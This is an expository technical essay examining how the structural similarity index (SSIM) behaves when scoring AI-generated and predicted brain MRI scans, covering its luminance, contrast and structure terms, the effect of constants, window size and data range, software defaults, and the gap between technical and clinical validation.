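# SSIM as a validation metric for generated and predicted MRI scans

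## How generated MRI scans are made and scored

The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely one image resembles another. It equals 1 when the two images are identical and falls as they become less similar. Engineers developed it to rate photographs that had lost quality in compression, and medical imaging researchers now use it as a standard score for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans generated by a computer model. They take a patient who has a real scan, have the model generate that scan from other information, and compute the SSIM between the two. Scores around 0.9 are common in brain imaging. Developers hope that generated scans will spare patients an injection or show what a tumour will look like in six months, so it is important to know what a score of 0.9 shows about a scan.

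### What the brightness in an MRI scan means

An MRI scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field, sends in pulses of radio waves and records the signal that hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, give off in return. A tissue's brightness in the image depends on the timing of the pulses, so hospitals run several timings, called sequences, in one session, and radiologists read the resulting images side by side.

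Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets*, describe the usual set of brain MRI scans. T1-weighted images (T1) show normal anatomy in fine detail. T2-weighted images (T2) are sensitive to water content, so swelling, inflammation and cysts stand out. Fluid-attenuated inversion recovery (FLAIR) suppresses the signal from the fluid in and around the brain, which makes lesions next to that fluid easier to see. A contrast-enhanced T1 image (T1C) is taken after the patient receives an injection, usually of a gadolinium compound. The compound leaks out of vessels where disease has damaged the blood-brain barrier, and those areas appear bright.

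MRI pixel values have no fixed unit, unlike those in computed tomography (CT), where 0 means water and about −1000 means air on every properly calibrated machine. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) notes that the same tissue can take different values depending on the scanner, its software version or the surrounding tissue. Two faultless scans of the same person can therefore differ at every pixel, which is a problem for any score that compares pixel values.

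### Synthesis, prediction and reconstruction

In synthesis, a model receives one or more types of MRI and produces another, for instance T1C from T1, T2 and FLAIR. This is useful because scans are often missing or unusable when sessions run short, patients move, or patients cannot have the contrast agent. Developers typically train the model on real scans of both types from the same patients, adjusting it until its output is close to the real target. Many of these models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Newer models are often diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the input scan.

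McNaughton, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Medical Image Translation*, found that 72% of the 103 studies they reviewed used GANs. They warned that a GAN can erase a lesion the patient has or add one the patient does not have, because it fits its output to the overall statistics of the training images, including how often lesions occur in them. An added structure like this is called a hallucination.

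Predicting a follow-up scan is harder. The model takes the patient's current scan, sometimes with the treatment or the time interval, and outputs the scan expected at a later date. The review *Synthetic Data Generation via Generative Adversarial Networks in Healthcare* lists simulating disease progression among the uses of GANs in brain imaging. The input contains no measurement of the brain at the later date, so any growth or shrinkage in the output has to come from patterns in other patients. But most of a brain changes little in a few months, so the input already closely resembles the actual follow-up scan.

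The purpose of reconstruction is to speed up a real scan. A scanner measures spatial frequencies line by line, and a computer converts the measurements into an image. If the scanner collects only a quarter of the lines, the scan takes roughly a quarter of the time (an acceleration factor of 4), and a model has to make up for the missing lines. To test the model, researchers can take a complete set of measurements, discard most of it, reconstruct an image from the rest and compare that with the image from the full set. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) used a fully sampled scan of this kind as the reference both for SSIM and for two radiologists, who rated the reconstructions without knowing the method or the acceleration factor.

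Evidence about SSIM from reconstruction applies only partly to synthesis and prediction, because reconstruction starts from new measurements of the patient. A tumour that appeared last month affects those measurements, however few the scanner took. A model that synthesises a T1C scan must infer a leak in the blood-brain barrier from images that may not show it, and a model that predicts a follow-up scan has no measurements from that date. Both can more easily get the disease wrong while the rest of the image looks fine. A reconstruction and its reference can also come from one acquisition and so line up exactly, while a predicted scan and the real follow-up come from separate visits. If SSIM tracks radiologists' opinions in reconstruction, that only weakly supports the same claim about prediction. Flaws in how SSIM is calculated apply fully to all three tasks, since the formula is the same.

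### The scores and the steps before them

A reference metric is a score that compares an image with a reference image. The simplest takes the difference at each pixel, squares it and averages the squares, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts that error on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{L^{2}}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here L is the data range, the span of intensities the image could take, which is 255 for an ordinary 8-bit photograph. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. The typical error is 10% of the range at 20 dB, about 3% at 30 dB and 1% at 40 dB. MRI has no natural value for L, so whoever computes the score has to choose one, and doubling L adds 6 dB without any change to either image. SSIM also depends on L. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results over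 the image.

Before computing either score, researchers usually normalise both images by rescaling them to a common range of intensities, often 0 to 1. Some groups also match the distribution of intensities in the generated scan to that of the real one, as *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* did after rescaling each image. These steps remove overall differences in scale, which is reasonable because MRI intensities have no units, but they also hide any overall brightness error the model made.

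Registration moves, rotates and sometimes warps one scan until the same tissue lies at the same pixel in both. Dohmen and colleagues found that even very small shifts between the scans clearly lowered most of the scores they tested. Resampling during registration can also blur the image slightly.

The Dice score works on outlines instead of intensities. A person or a program outlines the tumour in the generated scan and in the reference scan. The score is twice the area that the outlines share, divided by the sum of their two areas:

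$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Dice measures how much two outlines overlap. Two outlines of 100 pixels each with 80 pixels in common score 0.8. Dice is used to test a downstream task, meaning whatever people do with the scan afterwards. The score depends on the program that draws the outlines. If that program already fails on real scans, as Dohmen and colleagues note, agreement on generated ones is meaningless.

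A reference metric needs a real scan to compare with, which limits which patients can be included in the test. *C-WFDM* (2026) presents a diffusion model that generates missing MRI types from a T1 scan. The model can produce images for patients who never had the missing scan, but the researchers could compute SSIM and PSNR only for patients who did have it. These patients did not need a generated scan, and they may well differ from patients whose scans are missing because they were too ill or too restless.

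### Where SSIM came from and how common it is

SSIM grew out of the universal quality index, which Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik published in 2002. Wang, Bovik, Hamid Sheikh and Eero Simoncelli published SSIM in 2004 and tested it against viewers' ratings of compressed photographs. They wanted a score that matched what people notice better than mean squared error does. Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2024), in *A study of why we need to reassess full reference image quality*, stress that SSIM's inventors neither developed it for medical images nor originally tested it on them.

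SSIM is still very widely used in MRI. Dohmen and colleagues, citing the review by McNaughton and colleagues, report that 84% of studies that synthesise MRI scans used SSIM and 61% used PSNR. Those percentages are based on only 13 studies in the review's table, all of which turn one type of MRI into another. Of these, 11 used SSIM and 8 used PSNR. Including the 11 studies that made MRI from CT lowers the shares to 67% (16 of 24) for SSIM and 54% (13 of 24) for PSNR. The table lists an expert assessment for only one of the 13 MRI-to-MRI studies.

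A larger and more recent review by Dogra, Hu and Kang (2026) found a similar pattern in 41 studies of synthetic contrast enhancement. According to the summary in OC Academy's *Can AI Replace Gadolinium Contrast in Routine Brain MRI?* (2026), 76% of the studies reported SSIM and 68% reported PSNR. Across 15 brain tumour studies, the summary gives a pooled SSIM of 0.92 and a pooled PSNR of 30.6 dB.

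In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used only PSNR and SSIM as image metrics to score their synthesised images. They did go further than many groups by also testing tumour outlining and having two radiologists write reports from the images.

### Technical and clinical validation

SSIM is used for technical validation, which tests whether software turns its input into output accurately and reproducibly. Clinical validation tests whether the output is useful in patient care. Dohmen and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration requires both before it approves software as a medical device.

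*Synthesizing Contrast-Enhanced MR Images from Noncontrast MR Images Using Deep Learning* used both kinds of test. Its generated T1C images reached an SSIM of 0.91. Three neuroradiologists also compared them with the real images on a three-point scale, and their scores rated the contrast enhancement good or excellent in 88.8% of cases. Showing enhancement is the purpose of a T1C image, yet it was rated below good in about one case in nine, a proportion that can't be worked out from the SSIM.

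The two kinds of test can also disagree when SSIM is low. In *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026) generated prostate MRI from only a patient's age and a blood test result, and compared these images with ones that a second model made without any patient information. Average SSIM was 0.11 for both, though the team had to compute it somewhat differently for each. A radiologist who looked at 50 pairs found the personalised image more plausible in 76% of them, and rated it as more likely to mislead in 36%. The radiologist saw differences that average SSIM did not show, although with a single reader this is a pilot result.

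Clinical validation takes time and money, and is much less common. Only 37% of the studies in the review by Dogra and colleagues included a formal test with radiologists. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (2026), Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues reviewed 160 studies in a neighbouring field, images made from scratch to train other software, and found evidence from human readers in 50. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends always pairing SSIM and PSNR with a human evaluation of diagnostic quality.

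### From a high score to a scan that doctors can rely on

When a paper cites a high SSIM as evidence that its generated scans are fit for use, the inference depends on four premises.

1. The number means the same from study to study. Any fixed pass mark assumes this, such as the 30 dB above which *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* treats PSNR as a sign of high quality. There are reasons for doubt. The model of Zhang and colleagues, doing the same job of turning T2 into FLAIR, scored an SSIM of 0.934 on a private dataset and 0.863 on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans. And the T1C images with an SSIM of 0.91 had a PSNR of 64.35 dB, about 34 dB above the pooled figure for brain tumour studies with nearly the same SSIM. Taken literally, that is a squared error more than 2,000 times smaller relative to the data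 range. A different way of computing PSNR is a far likelier explanation.

2. A high average rules out an important local error. Zhang and colleagues show one patient in whom three competing models failed to brighten the tumour in a synthesised T1C image. Over the whole dataset those three models had a mean SSIM between 0.918 and 0.925. The model that did brighten the tumour had 0.930.

3. A high score shows that the model predicted something and did not merely repeat its input. The check is simple: compute the same score for the untouched input scan. The researchers in *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* did this, scoring both the generated scan and the original contrast-enhanced one against the real target. For follow-up scans the equivalent is the no-change baseline, in which the patient's last scan stands unaltered as the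 prediction of the next.

4. The score puts images in the same order as radiologists doing the task would. Authors often justify SSIM by its agreement with human perception, as the head-and-neck study does, and the scoping review *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation* still describes it as closer to perception than PSNR. But the original evidence for that came from people judging how good a photograph looked. A radiologist who is deciding whether a tumour has grown may not care about general sharpness, and *ESR Essentials* makes the point that an image with a low SSIM can still have high diagnostic quality if the key finding is clear.

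## What the luminance, contrast and structure terms respond to

SSIM compares each small window of pixels in the reference scan with the window at the same position in the generated scan. At each position, it compares brightness, contrast and structure, then multiplies the three results. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, chose these comparisons with photographs in mind. The light that reaches a camera from an object is the illumination multiplied by how much the surface reflects, but the object's shape doesn't depend on the illumination. Wang and colleagues therefore compared brightness and contrast separately, and called what remains in a window after removing both "structure".

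### The three terms

Call the reference window x and the generated window y. Five numbers describe the pair. Each window has a mean intensity ($\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$) and a standard deviation ($\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$), which measures how widely its pixel values spread around the mean. The fifth number is the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. It is positive when the pixels that are brighter than average in one window also tend to be brighter than average in the other. The luminance term l, the contrast term c and the structure term s are

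$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}$$

where C1, C2 and C3 are small constants that keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. The general formula multiplies the terms and lets the user give each one more or less influence through an exponent:

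$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = l^{\alpha}\, c^{\beta}\, s^{\gamma}$$

Almost everyone sets the three exponents to 1 and C3 to half of C2. The numerator of c is then exactly twice the denominator of s, the two cancel, and the formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

The luminance term compares the two local means, and the contrast term compares the two local spreads. Each term equals 1 when its two values match and falls as their ratio moves away from 1. The structure term would be the correlation coefficient if C3 were zero. That coefficient is 1 when the two windows rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when their patterns are unrelated and −1 when one is the negative of the other.

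The SSIM formula is symmetric, so swapping the two images leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a model omits a tumour from one patient's generated scan and adds the same tumour to the scan of a second patient, whose brain is otherwise identical. Both comparisons involve the same two images, so they get the same SSIM, although the first error could leave a cancer untreated and the second could send a healthy person for a biopsy.

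### One window worked through

On an intensity scale from 0 to 1, the usual constants are C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009, which makes C3 = 0.00045. Take a reference window with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, and a generated window with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.06, and let the correlation between them be 0.9. The covariance is then 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.0054, and the terms come out as

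$$l = \frac{0.4501}{0.4526} = 0.994, \qquad c = \frac{0.0129}{0.0145} = 0.890, \qquad s = \frac{0.00585}{0.00645} = 0.907$$

The luminance, contrast and structure terms multiply to give an SSIM of 0.80. The generated window is 10% too dark and has lost 40% of its contrast. The darkening lowered the score by about half a percent, the loss of contrast by 11% and the mismatch in pattern by 9%.

Wang and colleagues showed the same ordering on a photograph of a boat. They damaged it in five ways, each with the same mean squared error. Brightening the picture gave a mean SSIM of 0.990, stretching its contrast 0.917, adding black and white specks 0.775, blurring 0.705 and heavy JPEG compression 0.695. They counted this as a success, and for photographs it is, because a slightly brighter photograph is still a good one, while blurring permanently destroys detail.

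### The same change in bright and dark tissue

MRI scans are not lit like photographs, but an overall difference in brightness between two scanners is comparable to a change in lighting, and SSIM's tolerance of it is useful. When a contrast agent brightens a tumour, however, that change is what the radiologist is looking for. The luminance term responds to both changes in the same way because it uses only the local mean of each image.

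In flat tissue, both standard deviations are zero, so the contrast and structure terms equal 1 and SSIM reduces to the luminance term. The table shows how SSIM changes with the reference intensity when a generated scan is too bright by 0.10. The squared error is 0.01 in every row.

| Reference mean | Generated mean | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.946 |
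| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.984 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.993 |

When C1 is small compared with the squared means, the luminance term depends only on the ratio of the two means. A difference of 0.10 therefore lowers the term more between means of 0.02 and 0.12, a sixfold increase, than between 0.50 and 0.60, an increase of a fifth.

Suppose a large uniform lesion has an intensity of 0.60 in tissue at 0.50, and the generated scan leaves it out. Every window wholly inside the lesion still scores 0.984. But a window half inside and half outside has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the reference and zero in the generated scan, so its contrast term drops to 0.26. SSIM therefore falls sharply in a band a few pixels wide along the lesion's outline, but hardly at all in its interior.

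Even the outline lowers the score noticeably only if its edge is sharp. If the brightness rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over 40 pixels, the values inside any one window barely vary, and with the standard window (11 pixels across, weighted towards the centre) no position scores below about 0.97. Swelling and infiltrating tumours often fade gradually into the surrounding tissue.

In dark regions, by contrast, SSIM can penalize small errors heavily. On T1 and FLAIR images, the fluid inside the brain's ventricles can have an intensity close to zero. If a model leaves a faint haze there, raising the fluid from 0.02 to 0.12, SSIM in those windows falls to 0.33. The haze lowers SSIM far more per pixel than the interior of the missing lesion does, though a radiologist might not care about it.

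Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, demonstrated this asymmetry with plain grey squares. On the 0 to 255 scale, a white square (255) and a nearly white one (253) score almost 1. A black square (0) and a nearly black one (2) look just as similar but score about 0.62. When the second square is raised to 26, the score is already close to zero, so SSIM barely distinguishes between values in the remaining nine-tenths of the brightness range. In one of their photographs, SSIM responded more to dark lettering that most people would struggle to see than to an obvious change in the brightness of the moon.

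This appears to matter little in practice for photographs and video. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested giving dark regions less weight, on the grounds that people notice distortion less there. Plain SSIM agreed best with viewers' ratings on two of the four collections of images and videos, and the change improved the rank correlation by less than 0.002 on the other two. I would be cautious about applying this result to MRI, where near-black fluid and air can fill much of the image.

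### What the contrast term adds

The contrast term also responds to relative change. A drop in standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.06 gives 0.890, as in the worked window, while an equal drop from 0.30 to 0.26 gives 0.990. Blurring narrows the spread of values in a window and noise widens it, so the term responds to both. Only the contrast term changes when a model draws a lesion's edge in the right place but too faintly. If the step in brightness at the edge is half as large as it should be, the standard deviation might fall from 0.10 to 0.05, giving a contrast term of 0.81. The structure term stays at 1 because halving every deviation from the mean leaves the correlation perfect.

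### "Structure" means correlation

The structure term is calculated only from the pixel values in two windows and doesn't identify folds, vessels or tumours. If all pixels in a window count equally, shuffling the pixels of both scans in the same way can break a vessel into scattered dots without changing the means, standard deviations or covariance. SSIM for that window therefore stays the same. Wu, Qi and Shi (2013) similarly argued in *Image Quality Assessment based on Improved Structural SIMilarity* that means and variances mainly describe changes in brightness and leave out how structures are arranged in space. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found no scientific support for the idea that correlation matches what people perceive as structure.

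A correlation of 0.9 can come from a slightly blurred fold, grainy noise or a small metastasis missing from an otherwise accurate window, and the formula does not account for which of these matters to the patient.

The structure term can respond to noise as well as anatomy. In flat tissue, much of the variation between neighbouring pixels is random scanner noise, which differs from scan to scan. Suppose a technician scans the same healthy tissue twice, with noise of 3% of the intensity range. The two noise patterns are unrelated, so their covariance is about zero and the structure term falls to 0.33. The other two terms are 1, so SSIM is also 0.33. If the first scan is instead compared with a perfectly smooth generated scan, the luminance and structure terms are 1 and the contrast term is 0.5. SSIM is then 0.5, so the generated scan scores higher than the second real scan.

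### The lowest possible values

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller worked out the minimum of each term for the standard constants, with an example that reaches it.

| Term | Minimum | Pair of images that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance | 0.0001 | All black and all white |
| Contrast | 0.0036 | Even mid-grey and a fine black-and-white checkerboard |
| Structure | −0.9964 | A checkerboard and the same checkerboard with its colours swapped |

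In both the second and third pairs, the two images can look identical on a sharp screen at normal viewing distance, because each square is a single pixel and the eye blends the pixels into grey.

Only the structure term can be negative, which happens when pixels that are bright in one window tend to be dark in the other. If the correlation in the worked window were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the structure term would be −0.77 and SSIM would be −0.68. In MRI, a model could cause this by making fluid brighter than the tissue beside it where the reference shows the fluid as darker. Venkataramanan and colleagues describe negative correlations as very rare in distorted pictures.

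C3 limits how negative the structure term can get when the variation is weak. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a smooth ramp from black to white with its mirror image, so the true correlation in every window was −1. The structure term was −0.90 for a ramp 16 pixels wide, −0.10 for 64 pixels and 0.86 for 256 pixels, a high score despite the complete reversal. The term rises because the values in a wider ramp change less within each window, until C3 outweighs the covariance. Reversing a gradual change in brightness across a region can therefore lower the term only slightly, while reversing fine texture lowers it a great deal.

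Negative values also cause a problem when the exponents are fractional, because raising a negative number to a fractional power gives a complex number, which most software returns as an error or an undefined value. Multi-scale SSIM, a variant that applies the contrast and structure terms to progressively smaller copies of the image, uses fractional exponents, so its programmers have to decide how to handle windows with negative scores.

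### SSIM as rescaled squared error

A little algebra shows how closely SSIM is related to mean squared error. Inside one window, the mean squared error splits into an error in the mean and an error in the pattern around the mean:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\sigma_{xy})$$

The amounts by which the two factors of SSIM fall short of 1 contain the same two pieces:

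$$1 - l = \frac{(\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad 1 - cs = \frac{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

SSIM divides the error in the mean by the sum of the two windows' squared mean brightnesses, and the error in the pattern by the variation within the windows. In the worked window the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.0025 and 0.0028, but the first divisor is 0.4526 and the second is 0.0145. SSIM therefore weights the pattern error about 31 times as heavily, which is why it tolerates wrong brightness in mid-grey tissue.

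The second divisor also makes SSIM less sensitive to errors next to strong edges. If the same pattern error of 0.0028 occurs in a window that straddles a sharp boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both scans, the combined contrast and structure factor rises from 0.81 to 0.985. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller saw this effect in a computer-rendered scene with equally strong noise on both sides of an edge, where SSIM was very high in a broad strip along the edge. SSIM would similarly under-penalize a model for wrongly drawing a small lesion that touches the skull or the wall of a ventricle.

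Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012) showed in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index* that the square root of each of the two shortfalls above is a mathematical distance. The first is a normalised root mean squared error. Horé and Ziou derived PSNR as a function of a version of SSIM that omits its constants. For images of similar brightness and SSIM between 0.2 and 0.8, that function is nearly a straight line. Dosselmann and Yang compared SSIM and mean squared error on a range of images and found that one accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the other.

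The two scores are not interchangeable. The boat pictures had equal squared error, but their mean SSIM ranged from 0.695 to 0.990. Wang and colleagues also added noise to a small crop of the same photograph, which gave a mean SSIM of 0.30. They then altered the pixels step by step to raise or lower SSIM while holding the squared error fixed, and reached 0.93 and −0.54. The two scores can still correlate strongly across many images, because both get worse as damage becomes more severe. Horé and Ziou's near-equivalence also does not cover shifts in brightness, such as the error a model makes when it fails to brighten a tumour.

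### Does SSIM model human vision?

The original argument that SSIM reflects how people see rests on two findings about eyesight. Weber's law states that the smallest change in brightness a person can notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. Contrast masking makes a faint pattern harder to notice on a busy texture than on a plain surface. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the luminance term depends on relative changes in brightness, as in Weber's law, and that the contrast term responds less to a given change where contrast is already high, as in masking. They called the agreement qualitative. Their broader premise was that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene.

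Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that both findings concern a single view. In a Weber experiment, a person sees a spot of light against a background. SSIM compares the means of two windows from different images, and neither window is the background to the other. They make the same objection about masking. They also point to SSIM's link with mean squared error, which nobody considers a model of vision, and to the statement in the 2002 paper on SSIM's predecessor that "no human visual system model is explicitly employed".

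Venkataramanan and colleagues, who include Alan Bovik, one of SSIM's inventors, defend the perceptual reading. They write the generated mean as the reference mean multiplied by one plus a relative change, and show that the luminance term then depends almost entirely on that relative change, provided C1 is small by comparison. The same steps work for contrast. Their algebra is right, but they repeat the original argument and do not answer the objection about the single view.

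A better reply concerns masking. When compression damages a photograph, the viewer sees the damage on top of the photograph's own texture, so it is reasonable to compare the size of the damage with the amount of texture. This reply works less well for brightness, because a shift across a whole window has no background within that window. It fails for a tumour missing from the generated scan, because the scan looks normal and contains no faint pattern that a viewer could overlook.

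The brightness argument has two further weaknesses. Weber's law describes barely noticeable changes, and Wang, Bovik and Sheikh (2005) acknowledge in *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment* that it does not cover much larger ones. SSIM is also computed from stored pixel values, but radiologists routinely adjust a scan's brightness and contrast on screen, which changes the ratios of light that reach their eyes.

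*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim directly. The study ran 34 metrics on the kinds of simple patterns used in human vision experiments and checked whether their outputs followed human data. In the detection test, the reference was a plain grey field and the test image added a small striped patch, whose fineness and contrast varied between test images. In the masking tests, both images also contained a grating or random noise. A higher alignment score meant that a metric's output tracked human thresholds more closely. A third kind of test found the contrasts at which coarse and fine stripes produced equal scores, and measured how far these were from the contrasts that people judge equal.

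| Metric | Detection (higher is better) | Masking by a grating (higher is better) | Masking by noise (higher is better) | Contrast matching error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.330 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 | 0.507 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.230 |

SSIM did far worse than PSNR at detection. It was most sensitive to very fine stripes, whereas people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. That fits the ramp experiment, since a coarse pattern varies so little inside a small window that the constants dominate. SSIM scored slightly above PSNR on masking, but Hammou and colleagues group both among the metrics with little sensitivity to it. SSIM registered the added patch at much the same contrast however strong the background pattern was. This counts against the defence, because the test put patch and background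 in one image, where masking does apply. Multi-scale SSIM did much better at detection, so some of SSIM's failure there comes from working at a single scale.

The remaining support for SSIM is that it predicts viewers' ratings. In the original test, on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, SSIM predicted the ratings of viewers, mostly male college students, better than PSNR and two other metrics. Venkataramanan and colleagues later ran 13 versions of SSIM software on a larger set derived from 29 photographs, with blur, noise and transmission errors as well as compression. The rank correlation with viewers' ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across the 13 versions. On a harder collection with 24 kinds of distortion, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.76.

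A metric can predict viewers' ratings of image quality without working the way the eye does. But unless it is based on a sound model of vision, there is little reason to expect the agreement to hold for untested images and viewers.

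## How the window, the constants and the intensity range change the score

Computing SSIM requires choosing a window, two constants and a data range. Comparing SSIM scores from two studies assumes that both used the same settings. Different settings can change the local score for the same missing lesion from almost 0 to almost 1.

### The constants and the data range

Wang and colleagues tied the two constants to the data range L:

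$$C_1 = (K_1 L)^2, \qquad C_2 = (K_2 L)^2$$

with K1 = 0.01 and K2 = 0.03. For an 8-bit photograph L is 255, so C1 is 6.5 and C2 is 58.5. The scale of the intensities makes no difference by itself. As Dohmen and colleagues point out, multiplying both images and L by the same factor leaves SSIM unchanged. What matters is how large L is compared with the intensities actually present in the scans.

Take a window at the edge of a faint lesion, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the reference scan. The generated scan has no lesion there, only smooth tissue with the same mean. The luminance term is then 1, the covariance is zero, and SSIM reduces to

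$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + C_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\sigma_x / 0.03L\right)^2}$$

| Data range L | C2 | Local SSIM for the erased lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000225 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.0144 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.0576 | 0.99 |
| Any, with C2 fixed at 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000001 | 0.000025 |

C2 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the contrast-structure term, so the term approaches 1 when C2 is much larger than the variances, whatever the scans contain. C1 has the same effect on the luminance term. If a model erases a lesion whose standard deviation is 3% of L, the local score is exactly one half. If the erased lesion is fainter, the score in that window falls by less than half.

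Researchers can easily set L too large. Suppose the tissue in a scan runs from 0 to 1,000 but one bright vessel reaches 4,000, and they set L to 4,000. An erased lesion with a standard deviation of 20 then scores 0.97, whereas it would score 0.69 with L set to 1,000. Rescaling the scan to the range from 0 to 1 first does not help, because the vessel becomes 1 and the tissue falls between 0 and 0.25.

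Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, found that SSIM is sensitive to the constants for some images. Wang and colleagues had described their choice of constants as "somewhat arbitrary" and thought SSIM "fairly insensitive" to it. Baker and colleagues use SSIM to check whether compressing the output of climate simulations visibly alters the maps drawn from it. For one pair of rainfall maps, SSIM was 0.992 with the standard constants, 0.961 with K2 lowered to 0.01, and 0.754 with K2 lowered to 10⁻⁸. The score for a pair of temperature maps fell much less, from 0.9999 to 0.993. Lowering K1 alone changed neither score, because the local means of an original and its compressed copy are almost equal.

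Baker and colleagues wanted the constants only to prevent division by zero. They rescaled their data to the range from 0 to 1, sorted the values into 256 levels and set both constants to 10⁻⁸, the largest value at which the constants stopped affecting the score. When they replaced a whole temperature map with its average value, SSIM was 0.73 with the standard constants on the raw data and 0.0002 with their version. For a map with plainly visible compression damage, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.44.

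This remedy has a serious drawback for MRI, which has scanner noise that climate simulations lack. Two scans of the same flat, healthy tissue with noise of only 0.5% of the range would have an SSIM of 0.95 with the standard constants and 0.0002 with constants of 10⁻⁸. Sorting into 256 levels would not remove the noise, because each level is only 0.4% of the range wide. Large constants hide faint lesions along with the noise, while tiny ones make the score depend mainly on the noise. No value of C2 can separate a lesion from noise of similar variance.

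### What the software does when nobody sets L

Most researchers do not program SSIM themselves, so they often use their software's default settings. Three general-purpose packages are common: scikit-image, a free Python library; torchmetrics, a Lightning AI library for scoring neural networks; and MATLAB, a commercial program from MathWorks. The fourth row of the table covers the scoring code for fastMRI, a Facebook project on reconstructing images from faster scans.

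| Software | L if the user gives none | Default window | Treatment of a scan with many slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-image | Full range of the data type for integers; an error for decimal numbers (2 in older versions) | 7×7, uniform | 3D windows |
| torchmetrics | Largest minus smallest value in the data | 11×11, Gaussian | Batch of 2D images |
| MATLAB | 255 for 8-bit integers, 65,535 for 16-bit integers, 1 for decimal numbers | 11×11, Gaussian | 3D windows |
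| fastMRI code | Maximum of the reference volume | 7×7, uniform | One slice at a time |

The documentation for scikit-image's *skimage.metrics* warns that the library's estimate of the intensity range, L, for floating-point (decimal) images is twice the value most users want, because it assumes intensities from −1 to 1. Current versions require the user to specify the range for these images. Older versions used L = 2 if the user didn't set it, which raises the score for the erased lesion in the first table from 0.69 to 0.90. The documentation also lists four settings that a user must specify to reproduce the original method of Wang and colleagues, so the default score is not the published index.

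According to MathWorks' *ssim*, MATLAB likewise takes L from the type of number in the file. If a scan has intensities from 0 to 2,000 and an erased lesion has a standard deviation of 40, again 2% of the range, the window scores 0.69 with L = 2,000. If the file holds 16-bit integers, the default L is 65,535 and the score is 0.9996. Even erasing a strong boundary with a standard deviation of 500 would score 0.94. If someone converts the same file to decimal numbers without rescaling, L becomes 1 and the lesion's score is practically zero.

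The default intensity range (L) in Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* is the span of intensities in the generated images or in the reference images, whichever is larger, across the whole batch. One patient's score can therefore depend on which other patients are in the batch. A single stray bright pixel in a generated scan can also raise the score, because it enlarges L and so pushes the rest of the SSIM map towards 1.

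The scoring code from Facebook takes L from the reference volume only, so the model's output cannot change it. MRpro, a more recent MRI library, does the same, using the reference's largest value minus its smallest. Dohmen and colleagues prefer the joint range of both images because SSIM then stays the same when the images are swapped. That matters little in validation, where the real scan is known, and keeping L independent of the model's output seems more important. Taking L from each reference volume still gives every patient different constants, which a fixed range for the whole data set avoids. PyTorch's *SSIM* documents a version with no default for L, so the user has to choose one.

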